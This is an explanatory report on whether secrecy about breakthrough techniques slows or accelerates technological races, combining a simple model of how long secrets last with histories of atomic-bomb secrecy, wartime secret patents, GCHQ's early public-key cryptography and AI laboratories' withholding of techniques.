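# Does Secrecy About Breakthrough Techniques Slow or Accelerate Technological Races?

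## What secrecy can change in a technological race

In a technological race, two or more parties each try to reach a technical goal first. The parties may be governments, companies or laboratories, and the goal may be a bomb, a cipher or an AI system. When one of them finds a technique that the others lack, it has to choose whether to publish it or keep it secret. Governments have kept discoveries in nuclear physics and cryptography secret, and AI laboratories now withhold much of what goes into their models.

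Secrecy about a technique can slow a race or speed it up, because one secret can have several effects at once. Rivals without the technique fall behind or spend time finding it on their own. The whole field, including the secret's owner, can slow down because outsiders cannot improve on a technique they have never heard of. Rivals who suspect they are behind may hurry.

### Two kinds of secrecy and three outcomes

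Secrecy about method means withholding how something is done, though others may know it exists. Secrecy about progress means withholding how far one has got, so rivals must guess. A company that demonstrates a new AI model but publishes nothing about its training keeps only its method secret. A government that denies having a weapons programme keeps both its method and its progress secret.

A safety warning can reveal a laboratory's progress even if it discloses no technique. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning contains no technical instructions or performance figures, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival who reads it raises its estimate of the laboratory's progress. The rival may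 accelerate if it thinks it can still catch up, but is discouraged if the lead looks insurmountable. Ding proves this only for a hypothetical laboratory. The obvious real case is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, but Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Secrecy can change the date on which someone first reaches the goal, the margin by which the leader wins, and the intensity of the race, meaning how much effort the parties put in and how much safety they give up to be first. Each can change without the others. In an invented example, a leader would finish in year six and its follower in year seven if both had one crucial technique. If the leader keeps the technique secret and the follower needs until year nine, the date stays the same and the margin grows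 from one year to three. If the leader also misses an improvement that the follower would have made and published, the leader finishes in year seven, a year later than it would have. But if the follower becomes alarmed, doubles its spending and skips its tests, it may finish in year five without the technique, and with a less safe product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that openness could make an AI race closer was mainly about the margin, which a leader can use for safety work.

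The missed improvement in that example is a lost spillover, meaning help that one party's discovery would have given to others had they learned of it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews what happened when politics cut scientists off from one another. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects of papers on the two sides drifted apart year by year, so the separated scientists were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel. Soviet and American mathematics diverged similarly during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis could turn to a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. It is less clear how much the field as a whole had lost, since Clancy points out that the opening of Soviet mathematics changed neither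 the number of papers nor their citations very much.

### How a lead ends

Lead time is how long it takes a rival to get a technique, by any route, after one party discovers it. One route is independent reinvention, in which people make the same discovery without access to the first. The sociologist Robert Merton remarked in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the history of science contains thousands of such cases.

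Rivals can also steal the technique, hire someone who knows it, or learn it by talking to the developer's current employees. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, described engineers who ask other specialists for specialised know-how that no publication contains. The specialists most likely to have it often work for a competitor that makes a similar product.

Rivals can sometimes close a lead without any contact with the leader. They can take apart a product on the market to learn the technique behind it. They can also train their own AI model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is known as distillation. A laboratory's earlier papers may also show what it was pursuing before it stopped publishing.

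Inventors sometimes share new techniques freely with their competitors. Bessen and Nuvolari, who studied such cases, argue that these inventors could still earn money from what they shared because each new technology coexisted with an alternative for a decade or more. That condition is unlikely to hold in a race for a single prize.

The economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly information reaches rivals in ordinary industry. Using data from 100 American firms, he found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Neither kind of secret lasted long, but most of these firms had far weaker means of enforcing secrecy than a government has.

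### A formula for the life of a secret

A simple model shows how the number of searchers governs the life of a secret. Suppose that n groups, not counting the owner, are looking for the technique, and that each finds it at a rate of r per year. The chance that one particular group still lacks it after t years is e^(-rt). If the groups work independently, the chance that all of them still lack it is the product of n such terms:

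P(secret survives t years) = e^(-nrt)

The average life of the secret is then 1/(nr) years.

If five groups are searching and r = 0.1, each has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of solving the problem in any year. Their combined rate is 0.5 a year, so the secret lasts two years on average. If rivals then receive an existence signal, the news that someone has solved the problem but not the solution itself, more groups may start searching. With ten times as many groups, the combined rate rises to 5 a year and the secret lasts a fifth of a year on average, or about ten weeks.

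| Time since the discovery | Chance the secret survives, 5 groups | Chance the secret survives, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 91% | 38% |
| 6 months | 78% | 8% |
| 1 year | 61% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 5 years | 8% | practically nil |

Those lifetimes measure how long the owner remains the only one with the technique. The lead over any particular rival lasts longer. At r = 0.1, a given group takes ten years on average to reinvent the technique, provided that whoever reinvents it first also keeps it secret. A government worried about a single adversary should therefore use a very different value of n in the formula from a company worried about every start-up.

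Leaks add to the rate at which secrets end. If a technique leaks at roughly the pace Mansfield found, once a year, the combined rate with five groups rises from 0.5 to 1.5 per year, and the average life of a secret drops from two years to eight months. Two-thirds of secrets would then end through leaks and the rest through reinvention.

For decades, economists have used this kind of model, in which the time to success follows an exponential distribution. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) credits it to the economist Glenn Loury and calls it a standard way to model a research race.

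The figure of 0.1 per group is high by the standards of ordinary science. From surveys and publication databases, Clancy estimates a 2–3% chance each year that any other researcher will publish the idea of a typical paper. At that rate, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody has published it after twenty years. For important ideas, Clancy tries assuming 10% a year, which would leave 12% of them undiscovered after twenty years. The five-group example implies 39% a year. But races concern goals whose value everyone can see in advance, and such goals attract many researchers. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein structures in a common database, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one.

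### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that r stays constant. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, states the same assumption for mathematics, that a theorem does not become easier to prove over time. But techniques usually do become easier to find as instruments improve, computing gets cheaper and researchers publish related results. An existence signal can raise r as well as n, because a group that knows a solution exists has less reason to give up.

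Software flaws show on a small scale how a hint can lead others to a discovery, because many people hunt for flaws and the dates are recorded. The Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could locate a security flaw before any public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) sums up the case by saying that a mere rumour is enough. In the same account, which Willison (2026) quotes, probes reached a website within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion. A patch reveals much more than a flaw's existence, so the agents' success with a vague hint is the better example. Larger problems show the same pattern at a slower pace. According to Ding, OpenAI reports that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within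 days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, and when Google withheld the circuits for a quantum attack, outsiders rebuilt it in two months.

The assumption that groups make discoveries independently is shakier. If they did, and at similar rates, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large clusters are very rare. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiple discoveries, from Merton's 264 cases to 624 breakthroughs identified with a language model, and found a power law instead, with far more large clusters. Their own measure is loose because it counts papers that build on the same idea to address similar problems, which may explain some of the clustering. Still, the result fits the idea that some problems are ready to be solved and others are not.

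Some secrets are riper than others, so the average life is a poor guide to how long a particular secret will last. Suppose the riper half of secrets are lost at a combined rate of 0.9 a year and the other half at 0.1. Most of the riper half are lost within a year, but 31% of all secrets last more than five years, and the average life is 5.6 years. If every secret were instead lost at the average rate of 0.5, only 8% would last more than five years, and the average life would be two years.

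People who search with the same tools also tend to find the same things. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within a few days of each other. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once. A test by the security vendor Echo seems to contradict them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had three AI models from different developers search the same code. The models found 121 distinct potential issues, but only one was found by all three, and 100 came from a single model.

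The two observations can both be right, because two groups using the same model may overlap heavily even where different models hardly overlap at all. If a rival uses the same model as the owner of the secret, the rival's r in the formula is high, since that model has already led to the discovery once. If the rivals resemble one another but not the owner, they tend to miss the same things, so five of them count as fewer than five independent rivals.

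### Why the historical record is biased

We cannot read n and r directly off past cases because historians can study only the secrets that came out. In the United States, the patent office must withhold a patent application from publication, and refuse to grant the patent, for as long as national security requires (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 such secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024 and 40 rescinded that year. Few of these inventions can be breakthroughs, and 145 of the year's 356 new orders were of a type that concerns export control. But any important techniques among them are missing from histories of secrecy.

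The distortion can be large. Suppose a batch of secrets lasts ten years on average, and a historian looks at them ten years after their discovery. By the formula, 63% have come out, after 4.2 years on average. A historian who knows only of those will estimate the average life of a secret at less than half its real value. Missing very short secrets biases the estimate in the other direction, since a secret that lasted three weeks before two groups published side by side rarely gets a history.

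A data set that includes secrets that have not yet come out avoids much of this problem. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used one with more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws for which no public fix exists. More than half were still publicly unknown. The study estimated that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, with a quarter lasting less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. If exploits were lost at a constant rate with the same average, those figures would be 2.0 and 9.6 years, so the simple formula fits rather well, though it misses some early losses. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that the data measure how often a flaw became public, whereas critics of government stockpiling want to know how often an adversary found the same flaw and also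 kept it secret.

Merton observed that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. Once a finding is public, Clancy notes, the people who could rediscover it stop trying, so we can learn little from published discoveries about how soon a second group would have made the same discovery.

The other limit is that nobody can observe how the race would have gone without the secret. A rival that sped up after a laboratory went silent might have sped up anyway. Occasionally, a rule change provides a comparison. When the US patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, rather than at grant, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%, according to a study that Clancy cites. This suggests that secrecy had been causing some duplicated work. That estimate rests on many applications filed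 just before and just after the change, but a race between two governments for one weapon happens only once. A historian who says that secrecy shortened or prolonged such a race can compare it only with a hypothetical one.

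## Wartime secrecy: the atomic bomb and secret patents, 1939–1949

The race for the atomic bomb began in public. In December 1938 and January 1939, scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden worked out that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power an electricity plant or a bomb. By February the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Italy for New York, thought every nuclear laboratory was working on uranium.

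### The attempt to stop publication

Historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the campaign for secrecy to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science. In January 1939 he tried again with Fermi at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a bomb would work.

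By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, about two each time by their estimate. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing, but a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot published the same basic finding in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, and that silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read French results while withholding their own.

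Under the plan that Szilard's friends telegraphed to Paris, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr joined too, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

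Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. The team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. A confused American press release added to their reluctance by suggesting that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

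On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

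Silence might have delayed those programmes, because the experiment was hard and only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting it. The number of outside searchers in the formula for the life of a secret was therefore close to zero, but it would soon have risen because fission itself was public.

American physicists began withholding fission research in 1940, without any order from their government. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of that route in June. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors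 to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. It promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, and APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld papers.

### Did secrecy mislead the German physicists?

The most consequential secret may have been a measurement that Fermi and Herbert Anderson made in spring 1940. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which suited graphite, a form of carbon, for use as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite is far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior Columbia colleague sided with Szilard, and the value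 stayed secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite himself and judged it unsuitable. German physicists turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Bothe had let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length L, which indicates how far they travel before a nucleus absorbs them. He then calculated the absorption cross-section, a measure of how readily each nucleus captures a neutron:

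σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross-section, which measures how readily a nucleus deflects neutrons. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), Bothe found a diffusion length L of about 35 centimetres, while the correct value is about 50. Because L is squared, that difference doubles the calculated absorption.

After the war the physicist Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, blamed Bothe, saying that air between the bricks had spoiled the experiment. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject that story. When they simulated the experiment with modern data and the impurities that another German physicist had measured, they got within 1% of what Bothe's own diffusion length implies. His graphite contained boron, which devours neutrons. He did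 use too low a value for scattering, which inflated his result by about a fifth, but Fermi used nearly the same wrong value. Corrected for that error, the wartime graphites compare as follows (a millibarn is a unit of cross-section):

| Material | Absorption, millibarns | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite (Bothe) | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon's ordinary graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
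| Speer graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Purified graphite for the Chicago reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Fermi's secret figure for carbon was 3.0 millibarns, and Bothe's was 7.5. A German physicist who saw both would have suspected impurities. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron contamination in April 1941 without American help. A German Army review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding but concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. American physicists solved the problem with an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which they took up in the winter of 1941–42. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was severely short of coke.

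Park and colleagues make the stronger case because they work from the German reports themselves. A published American value in 1940 would have given the Germans an earlier hint, and a Siemens manager later claimed that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. But Fermi's team wanted 250 tons for its reactor. Secrecy probably denied Germany a clue without preventing it from building a reactor.

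### What the silence told Soviet physicists

Soviet physicists had been learning a good deal from open journals. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, urged military work on atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it published abroad. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a larger gain from open publication in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published a method for calculating a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish.

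The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted this work. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist who wanted to resume it, then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to demand a Soviet one. Secrecy about methods had thus revealed that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, though not that they had succeeded, so it was a weaker clue than an existence signal.

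A wartime item in TIME gave an obvious clue to the secret work. It reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research to print.

Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet project by itself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Moscow already had better information from a Soviet agent, who in October 1941 had passed on the British Maud Report, which found that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on the report at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, another review of the same book, says that Beria drew Stalin's attention to the Allied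 plans in early 1942. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also credit intelligence reports with prompting the Kremlin's interest, while the Wilson Center Digital Archive credits both the reports and the scientists.

Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, but kept it small. By early 1945 it employed perhaps a thousand people.

### Racing a programme that had stalled

The American effort grew out of fear of Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he and Szilard had prepared, urging President Roosevelt to support uranium research. The fear was reasonable at that point. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German universities were already studying chain reactions and bombs for the army by the time Roosevelt received the letter in October.

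The two programmes then went in opposite directions. By February 1942 Germany faced a long war, and the army would pay only for weapons it could use in the foreseeable future. The army handed uranium research to a civilian ministry, and in June the German leadership decided against a full bomb project. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer thought the physicists were not serious.

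Roosevelt had approved an American programme, later known as the Manhattan Project, in October 1941. In its peak year it consumed 0.4% of the country's economic output. Many of its scientists were refugees from Hitler who believed that Germany might be ahead. German secrecy hid weakness and so made the Americans race harder, an effect that formal models of hidden capability also produce. Einstein later described his part as the greatest mistake of his life.

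American secrecy seems to have had the opposite effect in Germany. It had alarmed a government that expected the worst, but it left German leaders complacent because they doubted that a bomb would arrive in time. Whatever they suspected about American research never frightened them into a comparable effort. British intelligence was secretly recording captured German physicists when they heard about Hiroshima on the BBC, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it had been an atomic bomb.

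Defenders of the Manhattan Project reply that the Allies could not safely have assumed German failure. Their case is strong for 1941 and 1942. Germans had discovered fission, and as late as January 1941 Fermi and Bothe ran the same test on graphite ash within two weeks of each other. The Maud Report said that a bomb would take two or three years, and nobody expected to defeat Germany sooner. Suppose that the project costs C and that an Allied bomb would avert a loss of L if Germany also had one. The project is worthwhile if the probability of a German bomb exceeds C/L. If L is a hundred times C, any probability above 1% is enough.

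The calculation is less favourable for the later years. C should include the harm from bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner, which nobody could quantify, and the probability should fall as evidence comes in. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to find out how far Germany had got, but it could search German laboratories only after Allied armies had reached them. Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, and the work continued even though the danger that had justified it was gone.

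### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945. The National Security Archive (2019) dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and about six weeks. Many Western politicians and officers had expected it to last much longer, but scientists who had met Soviet physicists before the war had not.

Spies had been giving the Soviet Union details of the American atomic project for years, but it took the proof of a working bomb at Hiroshima to make the country race at full speed. As late as May 1945, the leaders of the Soviet project were asking for only about 400 more people for its main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the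 project in some way, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

Within days of Hiroshima, the American government itself published a good deal about the bomb in the Smyth Report, partly to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin's finding that Soviet engineers used the report as a primer and as a checklist of problems to solve. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how a group of young Pennsylvania physicists, who had no access to secrets and were not experts in the subject, used the report and prewar papers to give seminars on reactors and the detonation of bombs.

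Spies supplied much of what the report left out. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists on the Manhattan Project, separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources helped convince Soviet leaders that the design was genuine, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it.

Historians' estimates of the time saved range from nothing to about three years. Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, a saving of two to three years. If he is right, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted six or seven years, and spying shortened it by a third or more. Gordin thinks it an open question whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view,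 arguing that checking a design is easier than inventing one, but calls the estimate a subjective guess.

Several facts support the lower half of the range. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started only in June 1948. The Soviet project took about as long from Hiroshima to its first test as the Manhattan Project had taken, even though Soviet scientists had a stolen design and knew that a bomb would work. Building factories and obtaining ore must therefore have taken much of the time.

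The hydrogen bomb provides another check, since Holloway found no useful leaks about it. Soviet physicists tested a first version of their own design in 1953. In 1955 they tested a much more powerful one that shared features with the American design, three years after the first American test of that kind.

However, the stolen design pointed the Soviet Union towards plutonium. Soviet uranium ore was poor but good enough for that route, whereas separating enough of the rare form of uranium for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

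Espionage may also have made the race more hostile. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, who had spied on Canadian reactor research, may have reduced whatever chance there was of placing nuclear weapons under international control. A leak to a rival can therefore both narrow the leader's advantage and damage trust.

### Eleven thousand sealed patent applications

Secrecy orders on US patent applications come closer to an experiment than the bomb does. Congress revived them in July 1940, and by 1941 the maximum penalty for disobeying one had risen to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) estimates that about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, were made secret during the war. They covered radar, synthetic rubber, cryptography and many other technologies. In radar's patent class, 61% of the applications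 filed in the peak year became secret. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once at the end of November 1945.

Reviewers chose the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would mislead. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross therefore relied on the secrecy orders' common end date, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed hidden for a few months. He compared secret patents with public ones in the same class for each filing year, and then examined how the gap changed between early and late filing years. As a further check, he used more than 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

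Among inventors who did not work for the government's wartime research office, longer secrecy reduced follow-on invention. Relative to comparable public patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern. The patent office printed citations only from 1947, so Gross also traced new technical words from patent titles. He found that words from inventions with long secrecy spread less.

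Most of the loss was temporary. The gap appeared in patents filed three to four years after the secret invention and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than forgotten knowledge.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from a single company, and customers may have found substitutes elsewhere.

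The effect on inventors lasted longer. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all placed under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none under secrecy, after adjusting for prewar patenting. A smaller gap persisted to 1960. Small firms and those without government research contracts account for most of the effect. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, though Gross doubts it, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

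These losses fell on American inventors and do not show how much the orders slowed Germany or Japan. Gross finds that the orders kept inventions out of public view. New words from secret patents became markedly more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. But secrecy does not slow an enemy that already has the technique, has spies who can get it or lacks the materials to use it, and it still reduces spillovers at home. German physicists without clean coke would have gained little from a paper on graphite, and Soviet spies could get information without the *Physical Review*.

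Even the total loss of innovation at home is uncertain. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so secrecy may have done little to slow them overall. However, Gross has no clean comparison group to test this.

Secrecy orders did not affect everyone equally. Firms working for the wartime research office could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on invention from their patents. Permission to share may explain this, though these firms also had a government customer to pay for further work. Szilard's 1939 plan had relied on similar sharing, with friendly laboratories exchanging manuscripts but not publishing them in journals.

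## Two cryptographic techniques found in secret and found again, 1969–1994

Spies make it hard to say how long the American lead in atomic weapons would otherwise have lasted. The timing is clearer for two discoveries in cryptography. In each case, people working for or with an intelligence agency found a technique and kept it secret, and outsiders with no access to their work later rediscovered and published it. The first technique, public-key cryptography, lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The second, differential cryptanalysis, is a way of breaking ciphers.

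### The key-distribution problem

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, usually a long secret number. Until the 1970s the sender and the receiver needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it before they could communicate securely. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes how banks employed dispatch riders with padlocked briefcases and the American government moved tons of keys around the world. Any courier might sell a key to the enemy. The number of keys also grew faster than the number of users. If each pair of users has its own key, 100 users need 4,950 keys and 1,000 users need 499,500.

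James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in CESG, the branch that protected government communications. In his 1987 memoir, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls having thought it obvious that nobody could communicate securely without first sharing a secret, because an interceptor who knew everything the receiver knew could read any message the receiver could.

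An American telephone company's report from October 1944 changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the receiver of a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had added. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared secret, because the receiver took part in the scrambling.

In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the same could be true of an ordinary cipher. He proved in a few minutes that it could, and circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970. He imagined three enormous tables, M1, M2 and M3, that anyone could have, including the interceptor.

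1. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in M1 to find x, and sends x to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and the message p in M2 to find z, and sends z back.
3. The receiver looks up z and k in M3 and finds p.

In symbols, the tables must satisfy

M3[M2[p, M1[k]], k] = p

Whoever fills in M1 and M2 can always fill in a matching M3, as long as M2 never gives two messages the same z for the same x. The interceptor sees x and z but not k. If M1 is in random order, the only way to find k is to search the whole table for x. In *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), the table has 2^100 entries, which would take about 40 trillion years to read at a billion entries a second.

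Nobody could build such tables either. Ellis had proved that his idea was logically possible, and GCHQ now had to find a calculation that worked like the tables. Its chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of such a calculation. Mathematicians and engineers at the agency studied the problem from 1970 to 1973 and found nothing useful.

### Two solutions at GCHQ

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls that his mentor described the problem in purely mathematical terms, as a search for a function that is easy to compute and hard to undo. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to recover them from the product. Cocks worked out a scheme at home that evening, within six weeks of starting the job, unaware of how many colleagues had already failed.

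*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) set out an encryption scheme in which the receiver picks two primes, P and Q, and sends the sender their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. The receiver can reverse this because he knows P and Q. An interceptor would have to factor N, which by Cocks's estimate takes roughly N^(1/4) steps, or about 10^25 for a hundred-digit N. The work of the sender and receiver grows only as a small power of the number of digits.

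In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated almost the same scheme, now called RSA after their initials. In their version the receiver also chooses an exponent e, which he publishes with N, and keeps secret a matching exponent d such that

de = 1 (mod (P − 1)(Q − 1))

This means that de leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). The sender turns a message M into C, and the receiver turns it back:

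C = M^e (mod N), M = C^d (mod N)

Take the primes 3 and 11, so that N = 33, and let the message be the number 4.

| Step | RSA, 1977 | Cocks's scheme, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver publishes | N = 33 and e = 3 | N = 33 |
| The sender computes | 4^3 = 64, which leaves 31 on division by 33 | 4^33, which also leaves 31 on division by 33 |
| The receiver keeps secret | d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves 1 on division by 2 × 10 | The exponents 7 (for the prime 11) and 1 (for the prime 3) |
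| The receiver computes | 31^7, which leaves 4 on division by 33 | 31^7 leaves 4 on division by 11, and 31^1 leaves 1 on division by 3. Of the numbers below 33, only 4 does both |

Both schemes rely on a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If a number is not a multiple of 11, its tenth power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and so does its twentieth. The 21st power therefore leaves the same remainder as the number itself. Raising the message to the third power and then to the seventh gives its 21st power, which recovers the message. Both schemes turn 4 into 31 only by coincidence, because the primes here are so small. Anyone can factor 33, so real users choose primes hundreds of digits long.

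Ellis considered the differences between the two schemes superficial. Cocks's scheme is RSA with e set equal to N. His method of deciphering handles the two primes separately, which later became a standard shortcut for RSA.

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, found a different solution. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), dated 21 January, describes it. The sender locks the message by raising it to a secret power, and the receiver adds a second lock in the same way and sends it back. The sender then removes the first lock and returns the message to the receiver, who removes the second. This works because the locks can be removed in either order, but the message has to be sent three times.

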